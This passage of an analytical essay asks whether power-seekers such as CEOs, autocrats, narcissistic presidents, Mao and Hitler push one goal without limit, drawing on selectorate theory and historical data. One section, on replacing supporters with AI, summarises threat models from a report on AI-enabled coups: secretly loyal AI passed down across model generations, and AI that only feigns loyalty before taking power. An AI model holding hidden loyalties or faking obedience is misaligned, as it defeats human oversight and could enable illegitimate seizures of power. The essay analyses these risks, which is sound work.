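The same problem can arise in a company. Suppose a chief executive who will retire in two years is considering a research project that will lower profits for three years and then raise them for ten. If her bonus depends on annual profits, she bears part of the cost and her successor gets all the benefit.

Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991) studied companies in industries that do a lot of research and found that chief executives spent less on research during their final years in office. The cuts were smaller when executives owned more of their company's stock, which makes sense because an executive who owns stock can benefit from a project's expected profits even after she leaves. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993), however, found that poor performance explains most of the changes in spending around a chief executive's departure, since a company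 in trouble is likely both to cut its budgets and to replace its boss.

If Dechow and Sloan are right, at least some executives cut investment in the company's future when they will no longer be there to enjoy it. An executive who wanted the company to grow as large as possible would keep paying for research until her last day, but one who only wanted to maximize her own wealth or fame would have good reason to cut it. The cuts therefore count against the idea that these executives are unbounded maximizers of the company's size, but not against the idea that they are unbounded maximizers of their own wealth or fame.

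### Heirs as rivals

A ruler can have a stake in the years after his death if he cares about his heir. Suppose his own chance of surviving each year is 80%, but if he falls, his daughter has a 75% chance of taking over. The family's chance of keeping power for another year is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95. If he values her revenue as much as his own, and the family's chances stay the same, taxing is worth 308 to him again and he has no reason to plunder. Olson saw this as a point in favour of hereditary monarchy, since a king who expects his family to keep the throne has a longer time horizon.

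But an heir is also a rival. Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor, and told a Scottish envoy in 1561 that people tend to look to the next ruler as they do to the rising sun. She knew this from experience, because rebels had hoped to put her on the throne while her sister Mary was queen. The Chinese Communist Party's 1969 constitution named Lin Biao as Mao's successor. Lin died in a plane crash two years later while fleeing the country, and the government accused him of plotting to kill Mao.

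Suppose naming an heir lowers a ruler's annual chance of survival from 95% to 90%. In the tax example, this reduces the value of his future revenue from 308 to 207. If he cares only about what he himself collects, he would be foolish to name one. His country may fall into civil war when he dies, but that won't affect his income.

An heir can also make a ruler safer. If nobody knows who will come next, courtiers may back a plot now to avoid being on the losing side later. A clear heir gives them a reason to wait, and a young heir has time to wait too. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and found that monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son inherited the throne.

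A ruler who hasn't named an heir may still care about the future. He may want his family to rule for centuries and think the safest way to achieve this is to keep his sons uncertain about the succession for another ten years. But if he is old and ill and still refuses to choose, he probably cares more about his remaining time in power than about what comes after it.

### Plans meant to outlast the planner

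Some rulers plan beyond their own deaths. In 1980, fourteen years before he died, Kim Il Sung presented his son to North Korea's ruling party as a future leader, and the family still rules the country. Other leaders have built huge monuments or founded movements that they expected to outlast them. These cases are evidence against the claim that power-seekers care only about the present.

Monuments are the weakest evidence of the three. A dictator can enjoy a statue of himself while he is alive, and a pharaoh who built a pyramid expected to need it after he died. A dynasty can also benefit a ruler immediately, because he may trust his son to command the army when he trusts nobody else.

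The founder of a movement shows more concern for the distant future if he gives something up for it. For example, he might let a council choose the next leader and accept its decisions, even though he can then no longer promote his friends. If he keeps every decision for himself and only talks about the next thousand years, he may just like the idea of being remembered.

China's First Emperor seems to have wanted his dynasty to last forever. He planned for his successors to be called the Second Emperor, the Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations. But according to the traditional account, he had not formally named an heir when he fell fatally ill in 210 BC. Two of his officials put a younger son on the throne and forged a message ordering the eldest to kill himself. The dynasty collapsed within about four years. The emperor's ambitions extended much further into the future than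 his preparations did, whereas a planner who optimized for the long run would also have prepared for it.

### Survival comes first

In online debates about AI, some people argue that enough selection will eventually leave only agents that act as though they mostly care about long-run power, because other agents will gradually lose out to them. If this applied to politics, we might expect centuries of war and intrigue to have produced rulers who are very good at long-term planning.

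One objection is that selection often removes leaders who pursue long-run power, because they must first survive the short run, and the two aims often conflict. Suppose two neighbouring kings have equal revenue, and one spends it on canals that will double his harvests in twenty years while the other spends it on cavalry. If the second king conquers the first in year five, the first will never see the larger harvests. Similarly, a minister who works on a thirty-year plan may lose his job to a colleague who concentrates on next week's vote.

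A king who plans far ahead can foresee a threat to his border, buy cavalry now, and dig canals once the border is safe. But while the danger lasts, he might behave exactly like a king who thinks only about surviving the year, and if it never ends, he will never build the canals. Selection for survival can therefore produce rulers who are skilled at staying in power without making them care about the distant future, and a long reign may be no more than a series of successful short-term decisions.

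### Harm on a short horizon

A ruler with a short time horizon won't spend thirty years gathering power for later use, but he can still do terrible harm. Suppose a warlord takes all of a region's grain to feed his army for the winter, including the seed that farmers had saved for spring. His army has food for four months, and the region has a famine the following year. He can cause the famine without wanting or planning it if he gives it no weight, which is easy when he expects to be somewhere else by then. If he had planned further ahead, he would have left the farmers their seed.

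Making a ruler more secure has mixed effects. A warlord who expects to govern a region for twenty years has a reason to protect its harvests, and the people living there may be much better off. But he also has a reason to train a secret police force, weaken the courts and take over the schools, since he expects to be around long enough to benefit. His time horizon was short because other people threatened him, not because of an internal limit, so it can grow quickly once the threats disappear.

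## How far does dependence on others limit a leader?

The people who threaten a ruler are often the people he needs to carry out his orders. Suppose he wants to shut down a newspaper. An official has to draw up the order, an informant has to find out where the editor is hiding, and police officers have to break down the door. Others have to collect the taxes that pay their wages. If enough of these people refuse, the newspaper will still come out, no matter how much the ruler wants to stop it.

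Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, lost this cooperation within a few days in December 1989. His government called a rally in Bucharest for him to condemn riots in another town, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. As the political scientist Milan Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Ceauşescu ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, but protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a brief military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

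### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out how much a leader has to give the people he depends on. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the mathematics. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. According to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), when Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the United States in 1992, the selectorate was the whole electorate, and Bill Clinton's winning coalition was roughly the 43% who voted for him.

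A leader can reward supporters with public or private goods. Public goods, such as clean water or national defence, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as a monopoly on sugar imports or permission to take bribes, go only to the people he chooses. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend on these rewards.

Suppose a ruler has a selectorate of 1,000 people but needs the support of only ten army officers. Giving each officer an extra dollar in cash costs him $10. Clean water would help all 1,000 people, but he would have to spend $200 on it to make each of them $1 better off, so cash is a much cheaper way to please the ten officers.

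A rival can try to win the officers over by promising them the whole $1 million, or $100,000 each, in his first year. But an officer who changes sides can't be sure that the rival will still want him afterwards. The new ruler could pick any ten people from the selectorate, so the officer's chance of a place is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Suppose that either ruler would normally pay each supporter g a year, and that the officer's discount factor is 0.9. Staying loyal is then worth 10g to him. Changing sides is worth $100,000 now plus a 1% chance of later payments worth 9g. To keep him, the ruler has to make loyalty worth at least as much:

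10g = 100,000 + 0.01 × 9g

So g is about $10,100. The ten officers cost the ruler about $101,000 a year between them, and he keeps the rest.

Now suppose he needs 400 of the 1,000. Giving each of them an extra dollar in cash would cost $400, so water is the cheaper way to please them. A rival can promise to spend the whole budget on water, which would be worth $5,000 to each person. Supporters risk nothing by changing sides, because the water also reaches people the new ruler doesn't need. The current ruler has to match the offer, which takes his entire budget.

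| | Coalition of 10 out of 1,000 | Coalition of 400 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving each supporter $1 in cash | $10 | $400 |
| Cost of giving each supporter $1 in clean water | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of a place in a rival's later coalition | 1% | 40% |
| What the ruler has to spend | about $101,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What he keeps | about $899,000 | $0 |

The contrast is so sharp because rulers in the example can buy only one kind of good at a time. In the full model they provide a mixture, but leaders with large coalitions still tend to spend more on everyone and keep less for themselves. In a talk for Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, one of the theory's authors said the basic rule is to pay the coalition just enough that its members would not do better with a rival.

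A leader who only wants to stay in office should prefer a small winning coalition and a large selectorate, so that he has few supporters to pay and can easily replace them. Rigged elections in which everyone may vote provide both. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think he depended only on the Republican Guard and his own clan. They admit that coalitions are hard to measure. In many Indian constituencies, for example, a local patron can deliver a block of votes, so a prime minister may depend on far fewer people than the election results suggest.

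We can't use the theory to learn whether leaders' wants have a limit, because it assumes that their appetite for money has none. In the 2002 model, a leader's payoff from a year in office is a fixed benefit plus every dollar she doesn't spend, so she always wants the next dollar as much as the last. But if she needs 400 supporters, she spends all the money on clean water, and a historian might easily conclude that she was devoted to public service.

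### How autocrats fall

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders from the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

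These figures exclude rulers who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of the ruling body or a hereditary succession, so we can't conclude that insiders remove two thirds of all dictators. We also can't tell from the figures why the insiders acted. A general who overthrows a president may believe that the president has gone too far, or he may just want the presidency for himself. If most plotters just want power, fear of a coup will lead rulers to watch their generals more closely but not to moderate their policies.

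Some rulers escape this danger. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can effectively stop him from taking their power only by threatening to replace him. But rebellion is risky, so the allies may let a small step pass. A president might take over the appointment of colonels one year and the secret police budget the next. Neither step seems worth risking their lives over, but after several of them the allies may be too weak to stop him. Svolik calls rulers who get this far established autocrats and thinks they are rare. His examples include Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi. A stroke ended Stalin's rule, a foreign invasion ended Saddam's, and an uprising ended Qaddafi's, so none of them lost power to his inner circle.

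Even an established autocrat needs people to work for him. Stalin could have any official shot, but he still had to run the Soviet Union through officials who might misunderstand him, lie to him or do their jobs badly.

### Loyal or able subordinates

How well subordinates do their jobs depends partly on whom the ruler appoints. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. An able adviser is useful to a ruler but also better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and so whether to join it. A ruler who feels insecure therefore has a reason to appoint someone less able.

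For example, suppose a mediocre finance minister brings in 100 a year and an able one would bring in 130. The ruler has a 95% chance of surviving each year with the mediocre minister and a 90% chance with the able one. If we value his future revenue the same way as the stationary bandit's, with a discount factor of 0.95, the mediocre minister is worth 1,026 to him and the able one 897, so he chooses the mediocre one. A very impatient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.70, would choose the able minister, who is worth 351 to him, while the mediocre one is worth 299.

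In this example, the ruler who cares more about the distant future has worse staff to carry out his plans, so he is less dangerous than you would expect from his wishes alone. He will also find fewer extreme options, because he has dismissed his cleverest advisers.

The size of this effect in real governments is uncertain. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. Rulers also face dangers that only able people can deal with. A king who expects a neighbour to invade next month may choose a brilliant general he doesn't trust over a loyal one who loses battles.

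### What subjects hide

Frightened subjects also hide what they think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and their envoys applauded him wildly after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Because he could punish anyone who booed, he couldn't find out whether he played well.

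Wintrobe concludes from this that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about their discontent, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues point out that repression also makes revolts easier to stop, because the ruler already has a large security force.

In their model, the ruler and the opposition both see a public sign of his popularity, such as a cheering crowd. He then decides whether to call out his troops, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, the opposition challenges him and he has not called out the troops.

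Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ruler is popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. The opposition will challenge him only if it thinks he is more than 25% likely to be unpopular. Keeping power without calling out the troops is worth 1 to him. The table shows what happens after a crowd has cheered.

| Regime | Chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Value of keeping power with troops | Ruler's choice | Chance of survival |
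|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 81% | 0.1 | No troops, and nobody challenges him | 100% |
| Moderate | 40% | 52% | 0.4 | No troops, and the opposition challenges him | 52% |
| Harsh | 90% | 32% | 0.8 | Troops | 100% |

The harsh ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering, but he is safer than the moderate one. He wastes money because about one time in three he calls out the troops even though most people support him. Gehlbach and colleagues also argue that partly competitive elections can help a moderately repressive ruler. If he wins one, even with some fraud, the opposition may believe he has real support and not challenge him. The information problem may therefore weaken a ruler less than Wintrobe suggests, although these results come from a model, not from data on real dictators.

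A ruler who hears only good news may also go further than he wants to. The minister who moved farm workers into the steel mills did no overall harm until he had moved more than ten groups. Suppose he would turn back if the harvests failed, because he doesn't want a famine, but his district officials are afraid of him and report good harvests every year. He has an internal limit, but he keeps going because nobody tells him he has reached it. In this case, his dependence on others makes the result more extreme.

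### One king and two coalitions

Dependence on others often forces a leader to compromise between goals. A prime minister who wants a canal may have to give one coalition partner the transport ministry and another a new hospital before the canal gets a vote. Leaders also lose some options because nobody will carry them out, as happened to Ceauşescu. Wintrobe's model includes a "totalitarian" type of dictator who maximizes only power (The Independent Review, 1999). But Wintrobe (2001) argues that no dictator can rely on repression alone, because he is never sure how much support he has. Even the totalitarian therefore has to give other people some of what they want.

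The people a leader depends on may not want anything milder than he does, however. The warlord who takes a region's seed grain does so partly to feed his soldiers, who would probably desert if he left it in the ground. Similarly, the ruler with ten officers may be willing to build waterworks for everyone else, but if he spent the officers' pay on them, he would lose the officers to a rival offering cash.

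When dependence on others restrains a leader, the limit is external, so he should behave differently where he escapes it. Leopold II provides a partial test. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who needed parliament's cooperation. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count only the Force Publique, the small army that kept him in control, as his winning coalition. His agents there used forced labour and terror to collect rubber and ivory, and very large numbers of people died. He did nothing similar in Belgium during those years. The difference suggests that Belgian institutions restrained him, though he may also have cared more about Belgians than about the Congolese, which would be an internal limit.

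Some leaders try to remove the limits that dependence on others places on them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders make their countries more autocratic to reduce threats from the elite, and more liberal when the masses are the greater danger. A president who takes power away from his generals may want it for its own sake or may only fear them, but in either case they will be less able to stop him later.

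### Replacing supporters with AI

Every ruler so far has needed other people, but advanced AI might change that. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, notes that "even dictators rely on others". Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. These people's reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders has been an important check on power. If AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize a country without persuading anyone to help. Strikes would no longer hurt him, and he could later replace even his closest allies.

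Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders, with no clear rule about what they should do if an order is illegal. The chief executive of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have each generation build that loyalty into the next, until the army is using some of them. Or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning political campaigns.

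Forethought's April 2025 argument assumes AI far more advanced than any that existed then. The systems would have to surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and they would have to control robots that can replace soldiers. Their loyalty, whether open or secret, would matter only if governments and armies used them. The argument doesn't assume a single leading AI developer or an existing dictatorship. It also doesn't require an army made up entirely of machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

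The selectorate example suggests that a ruler gains little until he has replaced almost everyone. If the ruler with $1 million needs one officer instead of ten, a rival can offer that officer the whole $1 million, so keeping him loyal still costs about $100,000 a year. Getting rid of the other nine saves the ruler less than $1,000, and he stops paying the $100,000 only when he needs nobody. A ruler who replaces his officers with robots still has to keep an engineer happy if that engineer can switch them off.

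It is also unclear how a leader would get through the transition. Until the machines are ready, he depends on the generals who buy them, the engineers who build them and the inspectors who test them, and many of them can see what they stand to lose. Forethought accepts that armies will be cautious and that there will be pressure to make AI systems obey the law, but argues that a war or an arms race could rush the decision and that officials may dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative.

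Developers might also be able to block one of the routes by training AI systems without ever producing a version that lacks safeguards. A reader suggested this in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, and a reply called it plausible. If it works, an executive who wanted a completely obedient system would have to train one specially, and his staff might notice.

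AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with the report's lead author, describes AI-enabled coups as a danger possibly comparable to misalignment, in which AI systems have goals their makers did not intend. The two dangers can also occur together. Forethought says a leader might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and later lose it to them. Much like Nero, he would be surrounded by perfect obedience and unable to tell whether any of it was real.

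If the systems are loyal, the main remaining limits on what the leader does at home will be his own wants and whatever resources he lacks. Forethought thinks many people may be opportunistic about seizing power, and would do it only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. Such a person fails the test of search, because an unbounded maximizer would look for ways to create the opportunity. But an opportunist in command of a robot army might still take far more than he ever planned to, since each further step would involve so little effort or risk. No experiment on the desire for power has offered anyone a position like that. The nearest historical cases are the established autocrats, who had little to fear from their allies but still needed millions of people to obey them.

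## Do the most ruthless leaders push one goal to its extreme?

Established autocrats such as Stalin had little to fear from their allies, so their conduct is better evidence of what they wanted than that of most leaders. But no psychologist tested Stalin, Hitler or Mao. Researchers have mostly rated company bosses and American presidents, then compared the ratings with what those people did in office.

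### Narcissists in charge of companies

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software firms between 1992 and 2004. They measured narcissism with an index based on the executives' photographs, relative pay, prominence in press releases, and how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews.

Executives with high narcissism scores changed their firms' strategies more often and bought more companies, including larger ones. Their firms' results were more extreme and fluctuated more, but no better or worse overall. For example, one firm might earn $50 million one year and lose $30 million the next, while another earns $10 million in both. Each makes $20 million over the two years, but newspapers will write much more about the first firm's boss. Chatterjee and Hambrick suggest that narcissists favour bold actions because they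 attract attention. If so, these executives were not maximizing profit, though they may have been maximizing admiration.

Steimer (2025) reports in *Why Narcissistic CEOs Take Bigger Risks When Business Is Booming* that narcissistic executives become bolder when their firms are already doing well. This counts against satiation, because we might expect an executive who has had enough success to leave a thriving firm alone. But a desire can return after it is satisfied, as hunger does, without being unlimited. An executive may look for a new triumph because people have stopped talking about the last one.

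The narcissism index has serious weaknesses. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of only 0.02 between narcissism and saying "I" or "me", in a sample that the blog post *Could this really be the end?* puts at 4,811 people. Most later versions of the index leave pronouns out, but the other clues aren't much better. In a simulation in which 601 people played a chief executive, an index without pronouns had a correlation of just 0.26 with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. The same people also scored higher on the index after a good year for their imaginary company, so a large photograph may be a sign that the firm has done well.

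Honsová and two colleagues pooled 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers measured narcissism. Its link with company performance was often weak or negative when executives rated themselves, but small and positive when other people rated them. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) also cites conflicting findings, with one study linking narcissism to fraud by managers and another linking it to less corporate misconduct.

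The most extreme narcissists may also be missing from these samples. Chatterjee and Hambrick thought that such people might alienate so many colleagues and make such poor decisions that they would seldom reach the top of a company.

### Presidents at war

The political scientist John Harden studied whether narcissistic presidents stay in wars longer. *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration* (2021), which he later published as *Looking Like a Winner* (2023), covered 19 American presidents and 11 wars from 1897 to 2008. His ratings came from a survey in which biographers and other experts answered a personality questionnaire as they thought a president would have five years before taking office.

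Lyndon Johnson had the highest narcissism score, followed by Theodore Roosevelt and Richard Nixon. International Business Times' *Wars Last Longer Under Narcissistic US Presidents, Study Shows* reports that the eight presidents with above-average scores spent an average of 613 days at war, while the other eleven averaged 136. On Harden's figures, the gap remains after allowing for the length of their terms, with the first group at war for about 26% of an average presidency and the second for about 6%.

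But a few presidents account for most of the difference. Johnson, Nixon and Franklin Roosevelt account for 84% of the first group's days at war, and Johnson and Nixon fought the same war, in Vietnam. Without their days in Vietnam, the gap between the groups shrinks from 477 days to about 112. Theodore Roosevelt spent no days at war as president despite his high score. George W. Bush has only 120 days, because Harden's data cover only combat between states and leave out the long insurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq. When Harden tried another common model, narcissism often fell just short of statistical significance. The experts also rated each president knowing how his presidency had turned out.

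Harden argues that the link, if it is real, exists because narcissistic leaders fight to protect an inflated image of themselves. On this account, most leaders will accept some damage to their reputation if it helps the country, but narcissists leave a war only if they win, see a better opportunity for their image elsewhere, or can improve their chances of re-election.

Harden compares Nixon with Dwight Eisenhower, who scored well below average. Both inherited an Asian war from a Democrat. Eisenhower travelled to Korea in secret and had an armistice six months after taking office, although his advisers had agreed on a plan to use atomic weapons if the talks failed. Nixon secretly encouraged South Vietnam's leader to stall peace talks before the 1968 election. Once in office, he had his staff remove gradual withdrawal from a memo listing options, and he later described a North Vietnamese offensive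 as a test of himself.

On this account, a narcissistic president cares less about the country's power than about how he looks. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), a related paper, argues that such presidents prefer to take on high-status states alone, while most leaders look for easier victories. A president who wanted as much territory as possible would attack weak neighbours instead. But a narcissistic president's desire to look strong may still grow. In a later interview, *On Narcissism and War* (2022), Harden said that a narcissist at war has grander aims and keeps raising his demands.

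### The Great Leap Forward

American presidents face voters and courts, and chief executives face boards. Mao Zedong faced much weaker limits when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. The campaign, meant to industrialize China within a few years, closely resembles the example of the minister who moved farm workers into the steel mills.

In 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. The following summer, his government set a 1958 target of 10.7 million tonnes, twice the previous year's output. Ordinary steelworks could not meet it, so tens of millions of people built small furnaces in villages and schoolyards, and many melted down cooking pots and tools in them. Some farmers tended furnaces when they should have been harvesting, and part of the crop rotted. The government reported about 11 million tonnes of steel, but later admitted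 that around 3 million tonnes were unfit for industry.

Reports of the grain harvest became even less reliable. Local officials competed to announce record yields, and some transplanted rice from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government claimed a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. It later cut this to 250 million, and the official figure is now about 200 million.

The false reports mattered because the state based its share of the harvest on them, taking grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imports. Suppose a county grows 1,000 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If the county's leader reports the true figure, the state takes 300 tonnes and the farmers keep 700. If he reports 2,000 tonnes, the state takes 600 and the farmers keep only 400. Later official statistics record how much grain the state took across the country.

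| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Taken by the state (million tonnes) | Share of harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 48.0 | 25% |
| 1958 | 200 | 58.8 | 29% |
| 1959 | 170 | 67.4 | 40% |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 51.1 | 36% |

The state sold some of this grain back to villages, so they lost less in the end than the figures in the table. Even so, the state took the most grain in 1959, when the harvest had already fallen by 15%. China also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

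Mao did turn back for a time. By the end of 1958 he doubted some of the reports, and in April 1959 he wrote to local officials telling them to ignore impossible instructions and report real yields. His government also lowered its steel target. At a meeting in Lushan that summer, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "right opportunists". Officials who admitted to shortages now risked being denounced, and the Leap resumed.

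A second and more lasting retreat began in late 1960. The government allowed private plots again, imported grain and sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Mao accepted some of the blame in 1962. Later that year he attacked the household farming that had helped some villages recover.

### Who was maximizing what?

Mao could not raise steel and grain output for long without accurate figures, and in early 1959 he asked for them. After Peng's letter, he punished people who supplied them, which suggests that he put his own authority above steel and grain.

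The officials below him wanted promotion, and many also wanted to avoid punishment. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) studies why some provinces took far more grain than others. It compares provincial leaders who were full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, one rank lower. Promotion to full membership would bring an alternate much more power, status and privilege. A full member could rise only to the Politburo, which had about twenty members. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) explains that most Politburo members had founded the party, been on the Long March or fought as guerrillas before 1949, so it was very hard for anyone else to get in.

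Kung and Chen measured overly heavy grain collection with an excess procurement ratio, which was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members than in provinces under full members. This difference corresponds to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate, and concluded that career incentives explained the differences between provinces better than ideology or personal quirks did.

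In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published these figures, warned that the paper may contain errors, including inaccurate descriptions of the models behind some of its estimates. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method, comparing officials who had narrowly become full members with those who had narrowly missed. The gap in grain procurement near the dividing line was about three times as large as the gap between the two groups overall. This supports the original finding, but it isn't an independent check because Kung also co-wrote the original paper.

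Even if the finding is right, full members may have taken less grain because taking more was unlikely to win them a higher post, not because they were satisfied with the one they had. If the Politburo had opened fifty new seats, they might have behaved like the alternates.

A contest like this can produce an extreme result even if nobody wants one. Suppose county leaders meet once a month, and each time the most ambitious claims a harvest 10% larger than the highest claim so far. After eight meetings, the highest claim has more than doubled. Each leader wanted only to do slightly better than his colleagues, and may have been horrified by the final figure. The contest still raises the figures as reliably as if someone were trying to maximize them.

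Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on ambitious officials. They found that rural areas had, on average, kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, but that death rates were higher in areas that produced more food per person. They attribute this largely to a procurement system that set quotas from expected production, took larger shares from more productive areas and could not adjust when the harvest fell.

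For example, suppose two villages each need 100 tonnes of grain to avoid hunger. The state sets quotas that should leave each with 140 tonnes, but both harvests are 20% smaller than expected.

| | Richer village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest (tonnes) | 240 | 150 |
| Quota (tonnes) | 100 | 10 |
| Actual harvest (tonnes) | 192 | 120 |
| Left for the village (tonnes) | 92 | 110 |

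The villages have 202 tonnes left between them, which is enough for both, yet people in the richer village go hungry. The state could have collected the same 110 tonnes safely by taking 92 from the richer village and 18 from the poorer one, but it can't adjust its quotas in time. A ruler who optimized grain collection well, and wanted farmers alive to plant the next crop, would have avoided this mistake.

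The two explanations are compatible, since quotas that were slow to adjust could cause hunger everywhere and ambitious leaders could make it worse in their own provinces. The Great Leap supports part of the argument for catastrophe, because people pushed a measure far beyond its normal range and it stopped tracking what anyone wanted, as in extremal Goodhart. But they did so largely because of rivalry, fear and inflexible quotas, and we don't need to assume that anyone involved was an unbounded maximizer.

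### Three dictators and the five tests

Of the three dictators, Hitler comes closest to passing the test of appetite. He annexed Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, occupied Prague in 1939 and invaded Poland that September. In 1941 he attacked the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, then declared war on the United States. Like the ruler with linear utility, he kept staking what he had won on the next war. Stalin was more careful. He took a great deal of territory, but in 1944 he let Finland stay independent in return for land, reparations and a naval base. The Finns had fought hard, and conquering them would have taken troops he needed against Germany, so he may simply have decided that Finland wasn't worth it.

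None of the three consistently put one goal above all others. In November 1943, when Germany was desperately short of workers, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district in two days, many of whom had been doing forced labour for the war effort. A regime that valued military strength above everything would have kept them alive. But in 1944 the Nazi regime sent tens of thousands of Hungarian Jews to labour camps instead of killing them immediately, so it didn't always put extermination first either. Stalin's police arrested or shot thousands of experienced army officers in 1937 and 1938. If he did this to protect himself, he put his own safety above his country's strength.

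Hitler spoke of a Reich that would last a thousand years, but he planned his wars around his own lifetime. In August 1939 he told his generals that they should fight soon because much depended on him and someone might kill him at any moment. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. Someone who cared about German power in 2045 would have left them standing. Mao wanted the revolution to continue after his death, but he didn't leave a leadership that could ensure it. Within a month of his death in 1976, his successors arrested his widow and her closest allies.

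The dictators least resemble maximizers in how they searched for extreme options. They would consider actions that most people would refuse to discuss, such as Stalin's deportation of entire nationalities. But a ruler willing to do anything may still make little effort to find out what works. In 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Mao's government had farmers across China plant rice far too densely, when a trial on a few fields would have shown that the plants choked each other. In peacetime, Hitler often got up late and spent his evenings watching films.

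Hitler ruled until he lost the war, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. None of them retired because he had enough power, which fits the idea that only external limits stopped them. All three sometimes drew back, usually under pressure. In March 1930, after widespread peasant resistance, Stalin called a halt to forced collectivization and blamed local officials for going too far, but he started again within a year. Mao's retreat in the spring of 1959 is a better candidate for an internal limit, because nobody could force it on him. But it lasted only a few months.

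### Are fanatics closer to maximizers?

These rulers also had ideologies, which may explain their conduct better than a desire for power does. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), David Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They define a fanatic by three characteristics.

- Absolute certainty about facts and morals. A party member who believes that the party can't be wrong will ignore a failed harvest even if he can see it from his window.
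- A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them".
- A willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them to the evidence, and so might change his mind. They cite Martin Luther King to show that strong convictions alone don't make a fanatic. He was radical for his time but rejected violence and worked with people outside his own group.

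They base the claim on 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. The two exceptions are Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

Althaus and his co-authors say they aren't historians and that several of their choices are debatable, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. They also write that power-seeking and competition were present in essentially all atrocities. This makes it hard to separate fanatics from power-seekers, since rulers such as Stalin were probably both. A better test would compare fanatical rulers with equally powerful and ambitious rulers who weren't fanatics, but there are few clean comparisons in history.

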